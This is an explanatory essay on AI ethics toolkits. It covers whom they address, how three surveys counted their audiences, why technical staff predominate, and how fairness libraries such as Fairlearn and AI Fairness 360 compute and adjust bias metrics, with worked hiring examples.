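# Who AI ethics toolkits are written for, and what that means for responsibility

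## What an AI ethics toolkit is and who can be its audience

An AI ethics toolkit is a packaged set of software, questions, exercises or guidance for finding and dealing with ethical problems in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The problems are of many kinds. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, mention faulty facial recognition software that led to the wrongful arrest of three men in the United States, and a New York City chatbot that encouraged businesses to break the law. The toolkits vary just as widely, as three of the 27 that Wong, Madaio and Merrill analysed in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023) show:

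- Fairlearn is a code library, from Microsoft Research and an open-source community, with which data scientists measure and reduce unfairness in a model's predictions.
- AI Ethics Cards is a deck of activity cards for designers, from the design firm IDEO.
- The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and its partners, gives community groups a list of questions to put to policymakers and technology vendors.

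Scholars have no agreed definition of "toolkit", as Wilner, Adavi and colleagues (2024) note in *From Concept to Community*, a study of toolkit designers. Wong and colleagues use a loose one, "curated collections of tools and materials", and some of the 27 items they studied are not presented as toolkits. They required a toolkit to give its audience something specific to do, so they left out articles that only inform or advocate. Kuehnert and colleagues make a similar distinction between frameworks, which set out principles and strategy, and tools, which supply concrete steps.

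It is still not clear exactly what counts as a toolkit. The list of 27 includes LIME, software that explains a model's individual predictions. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded anything that offers a single method of explanation, which would rule out LIME.

### From principles to toolkits

Toolkits are much older than AI ethics. A first-aid kit is one, and so is the small cloth-covered briefcase that the anthropologist Christopher Kelty describes in *The Participatory Development Toolkit*, an essay for the magazine Limn. Two development professionals, Lyra Srinivasan and Deepa Narayan, created it in 1994, and it held 221 activity cards, 65 pictures, 11 charts and a guidebook. As Wilner and colleagues report, Kelty argues that the makers of such kits take something that worked in one place, half-formalise it and pack it up for the next place. This makes a kit useful to strangers, but it also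 causes problems, because whatever was specific to the first place tends to be lost.

In AI, toolkits came after a wave of principles. Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, describe three phases. From 2016 to 2019, governments, companies and other bodies published many statements of high-level principles such as fairness and transparency. Computer scientists then treated fairness and accountability as engineering problems, and built software with metrics and methods for "debiasing" data. Critics objected that this software reduced fairness to a set of mathematical conditions. Others complained that the whole effort had focused on the "what" of ethical AI and neglected the "how". The current phase, of impact assessments, audits and standards, is largely a response to them.

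Kuehnert and colleagues cite a finding that 78% of technology workers wanted more guidance on ethical issues. A programmer can't tell from a principle such as "AI should be fair" which numbers to compute, or what to do if they look bad. Practical tools followed quickly. From a pool of 169 documents, Ayling and Chapman found 39 that offered one, and about half of these dated from 2020, the last year they covered.

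The growth has continued, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, now keeps a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026), a study of that catalogue, distinguishes technical tools, procedural tools and educational resources, alongside quality marks that label a system as trustworthy if it meets certain criteria. It still finds that the methods for putting principles into practice are often unspecified.

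### Who is inside the company and who is outside

The company that develops an AI system has technical staff, meaning developers, data scientists, engineers and analysts. It also has designers, who work out what the product should do for people and how people will interact with it. Its managers and executives range from the product manager of a single team to the board.

Policymakers, who write or enforce public rules, are outside, as are customers, who buy or license the system, and advocates, who campaign about it in civil liberties organisations or neighbourhood groups. Affected communities are the people whose lives the system changes, whether or not they use it or pay for it. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software is one example, though she has never seen the software and the landlord holds the contract. The landlord is a deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system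 to use, often one it bought from another company.

Ayling and Chapman make finer distinctions, with eleven groups that include separate places for lawyers, human resources, quality assurance and purchasing departments. They adapted their scheme from a table in a European Commission report on trustworthy AI, adding users, customers and shareholders, which the table lacked. Another category, the "voiceless", covers the natural environment, groups with little say in society such as refugees and prisoners, and workers in mining, content moderation and data annotation. The scheme counts annotators as voiceless even though they help to make the system by labelling the examples from which a model learns.

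The distinction between people inside and outside an organisation is also unclear. Wong and colleagues count customers, clients and vendors as external but concede that their work may be entangled with the company's. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded tools for governments and policymakers because they considered these roles external to an organisation, but kept tools for "impacted communities", who are just as external.

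A person or organization can also belong to several groups. A city agency that buys software to help it make decisions is a customer, and it is also a policymaker if it writes the city's rules on such software. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, a guide with worksheets that the City and County of San Francisco helped make, is for governments in roughly this position. Joy Buolamwini had an insider's technical training and had also been failed by the technology. As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, she found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She then worked with other researchers to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

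### Carrying out the steps, reading the result, bearing the harm

People in the same group can have different roles in relation to a toolkit. Here, a toolkit's audience means the people its makers expect to carry out its steps. An output reader receives the result, such as a report or a score, without carrying out the steps. Ayling and Chapman distinguish the two with the example of a development team that uses a tool to assess a system and produces a report for other people who can act on it. There are also the people the assessment is meant to protect from harm, who may neither carry out the steps nor see the report.

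A model card shows all of these relations in a page or two. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers release one with every trained model. The card covers what the model is for, what it is not for, the data behind it, and how well it performs. One of their two worked examples is a card for a model that detects toxic comments.

The developers of such a model are the card's audience. They write down the intended uses and the uses to avoid (one sample warning reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", a token being a word or part of one). They choose which groups of people matter for the model's purpose, test it, and report the results for each group and for combinations of groups. The paper illustrates the need for combinations with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company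 employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so separate figures for sex and for race would not have revealed a problem.

If a newspaper is considering using the toxicity model to moderate readers' comments, the editor who reads the card before deciding is an output reader. She can see whether the model errs more often on comments about some groups than others, and she can reject the model, but she didn't run the tests or choose which groups to compare.

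The third person is the commenter whose harmless post disappears because the model makes that error. Breaking down the results was meant to catch such errors, but he probably doesn't know the card exists.

Mitchell and colleagues include "impacted individuals" in their list of readers. These people might learn from a card how a model works or use it to pursue remedies, and the template has a place for a contact address. A harmed person can therefore become an output reader, but in a weak position, because the developers have already decided which groups to test and the paper expressly allows a company to withhold proprietary training techniques. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), a review of the format, records a concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model's outputs affect. The concern has some weight because the format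 is widely used; *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards.

### The development stages

Who can do anything about a problem depends partly on when it comes up. Kuehnert and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into nine stages, which in plain words are these:

1. Value proposition: deciding whether an AI system would improve on the present way of doing things.
2. Problem formulation: turning the organisation's need into technical choices.
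3. Data collection: choosing and gathering data, including how to sample and label it.
4. Data processing: cleaning the data and putting it into a usable form.
5. Statistical modelling: choosing a type of model and fitting it to the data.
6. Testing: checking that the system runs correctly and has no serious bugs.
7. Validation: checking that it is accurate, fair and lawful enough to use.
8. Deployment: putting the model to work within a larger process of decision.
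9. Monitoring: watching how it behaves over time and responding if it gets worse.

Ayling and Chapman's list is similar but includes procurement, the process by which an organisation chooses and contracts for a product. For a customer such as a hospital, which buys a finished system after most of the nine stages are over, procurement may be the best chance to ask what happened in them. Ayling and Chapman also sort many of their tools by when they are used. An impact assessment is a structured forecast of a system's effects, made before anyone uses it. An audit examines an existing system against a standard or a set of questions. Toolkit makers use both terms loosely, so a toolkit's name is a poor guide to which of the two it offers.

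Two surveys can assign the same toolkit to different stages without either being wrong, because they may define the stage differently. Kuehnert and colleagues classify a tool by the stage it addresses, whereas Ayling and Chapman classify it by the stage at which people use it. Kuehnert and colleagues' approach would place a model card under statistical modelling, even though many people read it only once the model is in use.

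### The imagined user

Toolkit makers usually name an audience, but sometimes only in vague terms. Amazon says SageMaker Clarify is for "AWS customers", meaning customers of its cloud computing business, and Google says TensorFlow Fairness Indicators is for "teams". Both toolkits consist largely of code, so people who cannot program can do little with them.

Wong and colleagues explain this gap with an idea from the media scholar Shannon Mattern, who argued in 2021 that a toolkit's design constructs an imagined user. She wrote that toolkits "summon" particular users through the knowledge they presume. No set of instructions can explain everything, so readers must already know whatever the makers leave out, and people who don't know it give up or never start. Deon, for example, generates an ethics checklist from the command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions to a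 computer. This fits a programmer's working habits, though plenty of other people could answer questions about the ethics of a data project.

The presumed knowledge can be commercial as well as technical. A guide to responsible AI from the company integrate.ai, which includes executives in its audience, mentions "quick business wins" and showing business leaders why fairness is good for business. It is written for a user who thinks in terms of risk and advantage, so it presents ethics in those terms. Wong and colleagues observe that ethics is presented to engineers as specifications to write and then meet.

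Model cards show how much a tool's stated audience can differ from its imagined user. Google says they are for "everyone… experts and non-experts alike". In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), which proposed a more accessible version, one participant said that the standard card looked more like "a summary of an academic paper". Another called it "fantastic for an engineer" but was unsure what it offered the engineer's client. These are only two people's remarks, but they are what one would expect if the card's format, rather than its stated audience, determined who could use it.

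Trials of a toolkit can easily miss this because makers naturally test it on the people they had in mind. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (2026) presents a library of AI capabilities and a set of "Value-Harm Cards" for designers. The first evaluation surveyed 30 design professionals with experience designing AI products, who watched video walkthroughs and rated what they saw. This is a sensible way to test whether designers find the cards clear, but it can't show what a newcomer would need explained.

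"Summoning" seems to me hard to dispute as a claim about who can use a toolkit.

 

Wong and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that toolkits shape what their users regard as an ethical problem, so users may stop seeing anything outside the toolkit as a legitimate concern. That is plausible, but their evidence is the text and design of the 27 toolkits. They inferred use from signs such as search rankings and contributions to open-source code, and did not observe anyone using a toolkit. A data scientist who uses Fairlearn may still worry about problems it cannot measure.

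## How toolkit audiences have been counted, and why technical staff come first

Most AI ethics toolkits are for technical staff. In three surveys, researchers counted toolkit audiences using different sources and different definitions of an audience. Each group found that technical roles were the most common audience and that the people affected by AI systems were the least common, or close to it. The size of the gap depends a lot on how they counted.

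### The three surveys

Wong and colleagues searched for toolkits as a practitioner might, typing phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit" and "values design toolkit" into Google in May and June 2021. They also followed up references in recent research papers. They found 57 candidates and chose 27 for close reading. Of the 30 they dropped, seven seemed to have few users, five were not about AI, five were mainly informational or advocacy material, and four were for classrooms. The rest were inaccessible, academic, for professional education or not in English. They wanted variety rather than a representative sample, so they were less likely to include a toolkit that closely resembled one they already had.

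They then recorded every audience that each toolkit named. One toolkit can name several, so the 27 toolkits produce 43 mentions:

- Technical, design and product roles have 26: developers and data scientists (6 each), designers (5), product or implementation teams (3), people who build technology (3), analysts (2) and user experience teams (1).
- Managers and general roles inside an organisation have 6: product or project managers (2), executives (1), internal stakeholders (1), team members (1) and organisations in general (1).
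- Outsiders have 11: policymakers or government leaders (3), advocates (3), customers (1), vendors (1), civil society organisations (1), community groups (1) and users (1).

That is roughly 60%, 14% and 26%. The 26% for outsiders is generous, because the one mention of customers appears to come from Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which developers in the customers' organisations would run. Moving these customers to the technical group raises its total to 27 and lowers the outsiders' total to 10.

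Another three mentions of outsiders (policymakers, advocates and users) come from Google's model cards, and all three groups only read the toolkit's output. Without them and the Amazon customers, seven mentions of outsiders remain, from six toolkits. Only three toolkits are for outsiders alone: the Digital Impact Toolkit, which a Stanford University lab made for civil society organisations; the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, for community groups; and the Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit, which the research institute AI Now made for legal and policy advocates.

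The survey by Ayling and Chapman, *Putting AI ethics to work*, separates doing from reading throughout. They gathered documents between May 2019 and December 2020 from web searches, citations, social media and news. Their 39 tools include standards, procurement guides and model contract clauses for cities as well as software. For each tool they marked which of their eleven groups would apply it and which would use its output. The marks add up to roughly these totals:

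| Group | Tools the group applies | Tools whose output it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers (including data scientists and project managers) | 29 | 1 |
| Delivery (product and service managers, domain experts) | 27 | 1 |
| Quality assurance | 21 | 1 |
| Procurement | 12 | 1 |
| Legal and compliance | 9 | 2 |
| Decision makers (executives, boards, elected officials) | 3 | 27 |
| Users and customers | 2 | 0 |
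| Vested interests (citizens, shareholders, investors) | 1 | 10 |
| Voiceless | 1 | 2 |
| Oversight bodies (regulators, courts, expert committees) | 0 | 21 |
| Human resources | 0 | 0 |

The table shows that many toolkits include executives as the people who receive the report, although the list by Wong and colleagues mentions them only once. Regulators and other oversight bodies have a similar role on paper, but a weaker one in practice. Ayling and Chapman point out that nearly all the tools are internal self-assessments, which generally do not require the organisation to publish anything. A regulator may therefore see the output only if the organisation decides to share it. Ayling and Chapman were most surprised by how rarely users and customers appear.

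Kuehnert and colleagues made the largest count. They ran many combinations of search terms through the academic databases Google Scholar and Scopus and took the top 100 results for each. Removing duplicates left 1,313 papers, and they added the tools listed in five earlier reviews, including Ayling and Chapman's. Many papers were about something else, such as using AI to audit company accounts. After applying their criteria, they had 226 tools. Two of the researchers separately labelled a small sample, and their agreement on roles was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

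Their published percentages for roles cover only the 82 tools that they classed as validated, which means that the makers reported some check of usability or effect, even if it was only a hypothetical case. Of these 82:

- 78.0% (64 tools) address developers.
- 53.7% (44) address designers.
- 18.3% (15) address organisational leaders.
- 11.0% (9) address end-users, meaning people who use a model's output in their work, such as staff who screen calls to a child abuse hotline.
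- 9.8% (8) address affected communities, a category that includes advocacy groups and the general public.

The shares add up to more than 100% because a tool can address several roles. The paper's "deployer" role means testers, auditors and system integrators, not organisations that put AI to use. The printed count of 151 unvalidated tools is wrong. Adding the 82 validated tools would make 233, but if the total is 226, the count must be 144, which also fits the printed share of 63.7%.

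### How the method shapes the result

Policymakers are missing from the last of these counts because Kuehnert and colleagues excluded tools for governments. Their figures therefore can't show that few toolkits serve lawmakers or public agencies. The other surveys had no such rule, and Ayling and Chapman mark about 25 of their 39 tools for use in the public sector. They also mark about 12 of the 39 as applied by purchasing departments, but neither of the other surveys has a category for those departments.

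The search by Wong and colleagues has its own bias, because someone who types "AI fairness toolkit" into Google probably already works in technology. A tenants' association worried about screening software would use other words, and might find other guides. The decision to leave out advocacy material removed items that only argue for something, but kept two toolkits written for advocates and community groups. It may still have affected civil society organisations more than others, since they publish a lot of argument. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed toolkits made by nonprofits, civil society and government agencies, and recommend that future studies look specifically for toolkits intended for policymakers, civil society or communities.

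The surveys also differ on what it means for a toolkit to be "for" somebody. Community Jury is a Microsoft activity in which a product team hears from people whom a technology may affect. Wong and colleagues recorded its audience as the product team. Kuehnert and colleagues counted it as a tool for affected communities, and it is the only validated tool they found for those communities at the stage of deciding whether to build a system. Both readings are defensible, but if "audience" means the people who carry out the steps, the product team is the better answer, and the 9.8% for affected communities is probably too high. That figure also includes model cards, which the public only reads.

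Restricting the percentages to validated tools has the opposite effect, because it leaves the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit out of the 9.8%. That toolkit is one of the few that community groups can use themselves, and Kuehnert and colleagues cite it as an example of one whose makers consulted the relevant people. Validation may also favour software, since running the code counts as a check and a programmer can do that in an afternoon, while a fair trial of a guide for campaigners would last as long as a campaign. Kuehnert and colleagues describe the same imbalance across all 226 tools, so the general pattern holds, but the exact shares for the full set could be different.

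The counts also depend on how roles are labelled. In this survey, "designer" covers product managers, compliance experts and specialists in the AI system's subject area, as well as people who design interfaces. More than half of the validated tools address "designers" in this broad sense, but there may still be few tools for designers in the ordinary sense. The broad label also makes managers look scarcer than they are, because the "leader" category leaves out the product managers who run projects day to day. Ayling and Chapman put project managers with developers and product managers under delivery. So none of the surveys gives a separate figure for tools aimed at managers.

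The two ways of assigning tools to development stages also produce different results. Kuehnert and colleagues classified tools by the stage they address and found that 59.8% of validated tools address statistical modelling, while only 17.1% address the initial decision about whether AI is worth using. Ayling and Chapman classified tools by the stage at which they are used and found that many are used early, when an organisation is working out its business case and design.

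Technical staff's lead among toolkit audiences seems unlikely to be a product of the studies' methods, because several of the choices worked against it. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded tools for a single type of model or a single method of explanation, most of which would have been for developers. Wong and colleagues passed over toolkits that resembled others, which must have put the many software libraries that measure fairness at risk of exclusion. Ayling and Chapman did not try to cover computational techniques exhaustively. A complete collection of toolkits might well be more technical than any of the three samples.

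The three surveys overlap, however, so they don't independently confirm one another. At least six toolkits are in both of the smaller samples, including Fairlearn, model cards and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and the largest survey includes the tools from Ayling and Chapman's list. All three cover only material in English. They show fairly reliably that technical roles come first and that affected communities rarely carry out the steps. They don't give a percentage for toolkits in general, and wouldn't even if their figures matched, because one survey counts mentions and the others count tools. They also don't measure influence, so a procurement guide that a national government makes compulsory and a code library with a dozen users each count once.

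### Larger and newer collections

Larger collections of tools are less useful for identifying audiences. In *Applying the ethics of AI*, Ortega-Bolaños, Bernal-Salcedo and colleagues (2024) identified 352 tools and sorted them by development stage, ethical principle, type of task, level of development and the sector that made them, but not by intended user. They hoped the list would help "developers and leaders".

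The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* does record "target users". The field comes from an earlier framework, the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI*, which defines target users as the people expected to use a tool to implement a project. The framework offers eleven named options:

- business leaders for an AI system
- technical developers
- IT specialists
- researchers
- system operators
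- executive management
- government agencies
- data scientists
- project managers
- human resources managers
- all employees

Any other target user, including advocates, community groups, patients and tenants, goes under "other". Consumers have their own option only in a separate field for the people a tool's use will affect. Another field, for the sector in which people will use the tool, does include civil society and trade unions. But a researcher who counted only target users would find no affected communities, however many toolkits existed for them.

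Software also gets into the catalogue more easily than anything else. The OECD automatically collects AI projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, if other programmers have copied or starred them often enough. The catalogue's description gives the cut-off as the 99th percentile in one place and the 90th in another. ChatGPT then fills in fields such as the target users, and people review the results. Somebody has to submit a union's guide to workplace AI for it to be included. The description gives no totals by target user, and any totals would partly reflect these rules.

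The catalogue is still growing. In November 2026 the OECD listed both TrustEval, an open-source toolkit that tests generative models for safety, fairness and privacy, and a data protection checklist for companies in Qatar that use AI tools. The checklist is for deployers, who barely appear in the earlier surveys. Two entries are too few to support an estimate.

No count of audiences comparable to the three surveys seems to have come out in 2026. The closest work, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), reviews 161 studies of how companies practise responsible AI. It defines tools as computational systems that enable "technical roles" to do this work, and classes guidelines and documentation separately as processes. On that definition every tool is for technical staff, so there would be no other audiences to count.

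Their findings suggest that the older counts could be out of date in one respect. Until about 2022, most of the practitioners in these studies knew little about software toolkits, and some had never heard of them. Since 2023, many report using them. Over the same period, researchers have found more people outside technical roles taking part, such as user experience researchers who help test for unfairness and programme managers who coordinate work on transparency. Toolkit makers may have noticed and started writing for them, but Deng and colleagues' review can't show whether they have, because it studied what practitioners do, not whom toolkits address.

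### Why technical staff come first

The technology industry's involvement may explain why most of the 27 toolkits that Wong and colleagues analysed name nobody outside an organisation. Companies made or helped to make 16 of the 27, and only two of those 16 name outsiders. One of the two is Amazon's, which names its cloud customers. Of the 11 toolkits from other makers, six name outsiders.

A difficulty is that companies also release more software, and software may favour technical users whoever makes it. The details that Wong and colleagues published for each toolkit make it possible to separate the two, at least roughly:

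| Maker and format | Toolkits | Toolkits that name an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Company, software | 10 | 1 (Amazon's) |
| Company, other formats | 6 | 1 |
| Other makers, software | 3 | 1 |
| Other makers, other formats | 8 | 5 |

Among toolkits that are not software, those from companies still name outsiders much less often (one in six, against five in eight), so who makes a toolkit seems to matter apart from its format. But the numbers are very small, the researchers chose the sample for variety, and reclassifying two or three toolkits would change the result.

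Company authorship can't fully explain why technical staff come first. The marks in Ayling and Chapman's results show that companies helped make about 14 of the 39 tools, while developers apply about 29. Even if all 14 company tools were for developers, about 15 other developer tools would have come from universities, governments and nonprofits. Nonprofits helped make about 12 of the tools, but only about three are for nonprofits to use. Ayling and Chapman add that academic and corporate research are hard to tell apart, because scientists move between them and companies fund university work. Industry may therefore have more influence than a list of makers suggests.

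A broader version of the idea, that people write toolkits for people like themselves, fits the evidence better. In the sample of Wong and colleagues, the design firm IDEO wrote for designers, and AI Now, which works on policy, wrote for policy advocates. San Francisco helped make a guide for government leaders. DrivenData, which made the ethics checklist Deon, is listed as a nonprofit, but its toolkit is for developers. If this is right, technical staff come first because technical people make most of the toolkits, whoever employs them. The pattern comes from a handful of cases, and nobody appears to have tested it.

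Code is also easy to share, which could make it more common and certainly makes it easier to find. A programmer can publish a library for free, and people in other countries can run it the same day. A workshop for residents needs a room, a facilitator and probably a translator, and it has to be adapted for each new town. The OECD collects software automatically because GitHub supplies figures on its popularity. Wong and colleagues treated contributions to open-source code as one sign that people used a toolkit, and they excluded seven candidates that seemed to have little use. A paper guide that campaigners photocopy leaves no comparable record. So there is decent evidence that code is easier to find, but these surveys provide none that people make more of it because it is easy to share.

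The need to work with code can't explain why so many toolkits that aren't software are also for technical staff. Only about four of the 39 tools in Ayling and Chapman's survey are technical software, yet developers apply about 29. Most of those 29 must therefore be checklists, assessments and other documents that lawyers or executives could in principle complete. Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues also found that non-technical resources, such as frameworks, guidelines and reports, outnumber technical ones across the life cycle as a whole.

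There is little evidence for the popular explanation that research incentives lead to more toolkits for technical staff. On this account, a computer scientist who invents a fairness metric can test it on a standard dataset, show that it beats the previous one and publish the result, whereas a guide for tenants takes longer and may not count as research. Kuehnert and colleagues do attribute the concentration on data and modelling partly to a strong emphasis on technical tools in responsible AI research, and note that a survey of audit tools by Ojewale and colleagues found the same trend. They also warn that published work may over-represent well-funded areas. But the emphasis on technical tools need not come from incentives, and none of the surveys looked at funding, hiring or what journals accept. Wong and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since they left out academic tools that practitioners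 did not seem to use, and technical roles were still the most common audience by a wide margin. Incentives might explain why academic papers contain so many tools for developers, but they do less to explain the toolkits that companies release and maintain.

The last explanation concerns what toolkit makers believe. Kuehnert and colleagues "suspect" that developers and designers get most of the tools because people see them as the main actors in AI development, but the researchers did not ask any makers. There is good evidence that the belief exists, because it is explicit in some toolkits. Deon's documentation refers to "the developers that have influence over how data science gets done", and Wong and colleagues found that toolkits often present individual data scientists or their teams as able to change important design decisions.

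It is harder to show that the belief came first. Someone who has already decided to write for developers has a motive to tell them that they matter. The belief might also be correct for some problems. If a model makes more errors for one group than another, for example, a developer will be the one who retrains it. Interviews could help if researchers asked toolkit makers which other audiences they had considered and why they decided against them. Comparing toolkits from before and after their makers learned who makes the decisions in the organisations that use them could also help.

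## Tools for developers, data scientists and designers

Developers, data scientists and designers have four main kinds of tool: fairness libraries, documentation templates, checklists and workshop cards, and test suites for language models. A company could use all four on a hiring screen, software that scores job applicants and picks the ones a recruiter will see.

### Fairness libraries

A fairness library, such as Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360, is a package of code that data scientists add to the programs they write to build or test models. IBM Research's launch announcement, *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, names data scientists, data engineers and developers as the practitioners the library should reach.

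To check a hiring screen for bias, a data scientist needs a table with a row for each applicant. One column gives the applicant's group, such as sex or race, and another gives the screen's decision. Some measures also need a column with the right answer, such as whether the applicant was qualified. AI Fairness 360 requires her to state, in a function's settings, which outcome is favourable and which group is "privileged". *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) uses that term for a group with a historical, systematic advantage, so choosing the group is a judgement about society.

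Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the screen shortlists 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The basic calculation is short:

- The selection rates are 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50 for men and 30 ÷ 100 = 0.30 for women.
- The difference is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, where 0 would mean equal rates.
- The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, where 1 would mean equal rates.

Equal selection rates are called demographic parity. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* defines the demographic parity difference as the highest group's rate minus the lowest, and the ratio as the lowest divided by the highest. With five ethnic groups, these numbers describe only the highest and lowest rates, and a developer has to look at the separate rates to see which groups they belong to. AI Fairness 360 would report a gap of 0.20 in the privileged group's favour as −0.20, because it subtracts the privileged group's rate from the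 other group's.

People often compare the ratio with the four-fifths guideline, a threshold of 0.80 from US employment regulation. The screen's 0.60 is well below it. With 50 men on it, the shortlist would need at least 40 women to meet the guideline.

### What the four-fifths guideline leaves open

A hiring screen that passes the guideline can still be illegal. Fairlearn's makers explain that a ratio below 0.80 can help establish a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence for a discrimination claim to go forward, but that other statistics can too. A company whose screen scores 0.85 could therefore still face a claim. Even with a score of 0.60, a company could win, because the court would look at the particulars of the case and at what caused the gap.

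Correcting the numbers can also cause legal trouble. Fairlearn's makers cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial disparities.

The guideline is part of a wider legal doctrine called disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because it disadvantages one group more than another. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that responsible AI researchers treated this one part of the doctrine as the whole. The selection-rate ratio in AI Fairness 360 is even named "disparate impact". Fairlearn's makers try to avoid legal terms for this reason, and write that the guideline has no validity outside US federal employment law. Audit-AI, another library, takes its measures and its test of statistical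 significance from US employment regulators, and Wong and colleagues note that its documentation doesn't discuss whether that definition of fairness suits other countries or uses.

Even in the United States, the official position on disparate impact is changing. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing cases that rest on it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring. The agencies' decisions will not change a threshold of 0.80 already written into a company's code.

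Fairness is harder still to read off the ratio. Fairlearn's makers borrow an example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in which a company chooses carefully from one group and carelessly from another. With invented numbers for the hiring screen, it could look like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 60 |
| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 48 | 27 |
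| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Unqualified applicants on the shortlist | 2 | 18 |
| Total on the shortlist | 50 | 45 |

The selection rates are now 0.50 and 0.45, so the ratio is 0.90 and the screen passes easily. But a qualified man has an 80% chance of reaching the shortlist, while a woman has a 45% chance whether or not she is qualified, because the screen picks women at random. Many of the women it picked will do badly at interview, and the company may conclude that women are weaker candidates.

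Other measures catch this. Equal opportunity compares the rates for qualified people, which differ here by 0.35. Equalised odds also compares the rates for unqualified people, which are 5% for men and 45% for women. Fairlearn reports the larger of the two gaps, 0.40. But both measures depend on the column that records who was qualified. If that column comes from the ratings of managers who underrated women, the library will treat those ratings as correct.

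A bad ratio can also mislead. In 1973, men who applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, were more likely to get in than women. When researchers looked at each department, they found that women tended to apply to the more competitive ones. Only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. In the same way, women might do worse in the hiring screen overall because more of them applied for the jobs with the fewest openings.

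It therefore makes sense to break the results down further, but this makes the groups smaller. With 100 applicants of each sex, a gap as large as 50 men selected against 30 women would rarely arise by chance (a standard test gives a probability of about 0.004). With 10 of each, selecting five men and three women would give the same ratio of 0.60, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.80.

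The worked example in Fairlearn's documentation happens to show how much a fairness score can depend on a few people. It has 18 people in three groups. The selection-rate difference is 0.25, but the equalised odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible score. That score depends on three people. The model wrongly selected both unqualified members of one group and correctly rejected the only unqualified member of another.

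### Changing the model

Libraries also include methods for reducing a gap. The first release of AI Fairness 360 had nine, which Bellamy and colleagues sort by what the user can change: the training data, the learning procedure or the finished predictions.

Reweighing changes how much each record in the training data counts. Suppose a hiring model will learn from past decisions in which the company hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The overall rate was 40%, so if hiring had been unrelated to sex, the company would have hired 40 men and 40 women. Reweighing therefore gives each hired woman a weight of 40 ÷ 30, or about 1.33, and each hired man a weight of 40 ÷ 50, or 0.80. Rejected men get a weight of 1.20 and rejected women about 0.86. This makes the weighted hiring rates equal without changing any facts about the applicants. The model may still produce unequal shortlists, because it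 can learn from other details that differ between men and women, so the developer has to measure its results again.

If the company bought the screen and can't retrain it, it can change only the screen's predictions. One way to do this, reject option classification, takes the cases where the model is least certain and gives the favourable outcome to members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to members of the privileged group. This treats two similar applicants differently because of their group, so a company should speak to a lawyer before using it for hiring, although the code will run without legal advice.

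Bellamy and colleagues tested their methods on three public datasets about income, credit and reoffending, using 25 random splits of each. On the income data, reweighing improved fairness without much loss of accuracy. Reject option classification improved it "quite a bit" but made the model significantly less accurate, and two other methods that adjust predictions changed little. The results were much less certain on the credit data, which has only 1,000 records. These experiments are useful for choosing between methods, but they can't show whether anyone got a fairer decision, because they measure changes in metrics on old data.

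### What the makers say a library can't do

The makers of both libraries acknowledge their limits. Bellamy and colleagues write that their metrics "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". The metrics cover distributive justice, meaning who gets which benefits, but leave out compensatory justice, such as what a company owes an applicant it has wrongly rejected. In guidance quoted in Wenink's *AI Fairness 360*, IBM restricts the toolkit to "a very limited setting", namely decisions about allocation or risk where the protected groups are well defined and a statistical idea of sameness makes sense. Even there, IBM calls the code a starting point for a broader discussion among stakeholders.

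Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* says the package is best at handling allocation harms, such as losing a job opportunity, and quality-of-service harms, such as a face recognition system that works badly for some people. Fairlearn's makers chose these harms because they are the easiest to measure. Stereotyping and erasure are harder to measure. An example of erasure is a search for historical sites near St. Louis that omits the Native American city of Cahokia.

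Fairlearn's makers also point out that group metrics ignore procedural justice, which is whether the process itself was fair. An applicant might reasonably object that nobody gave her a reason or a chance to correct a mistake, and selection rates wouldn't show this. Sometimes two metrics conflict and no model can satisfy both. The makers say mathematics can't settle such a conflict, because it comes from different ideas of what fairness is. *How to talk and write about fairness in AI*, Fairlearn's instructions to contributors, says to avoid words like "debias" and "solve", since nobody can guarantee a fair system.

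I think these caveats are right, but they leave the user with a difficult job. AI Fairness 360 began with 71 metrics, and O'Reilly's guide to the toolkit, *Understanding and Measuring Bias with AIF 360*, counts 77. The guide recommends choosing several with the help of subject experts and key stakeholders in the organisation. So the library is written for data scientists, but they can't use it well without help from colleagues, to whom it offers much less.

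### Model cards and datasheets

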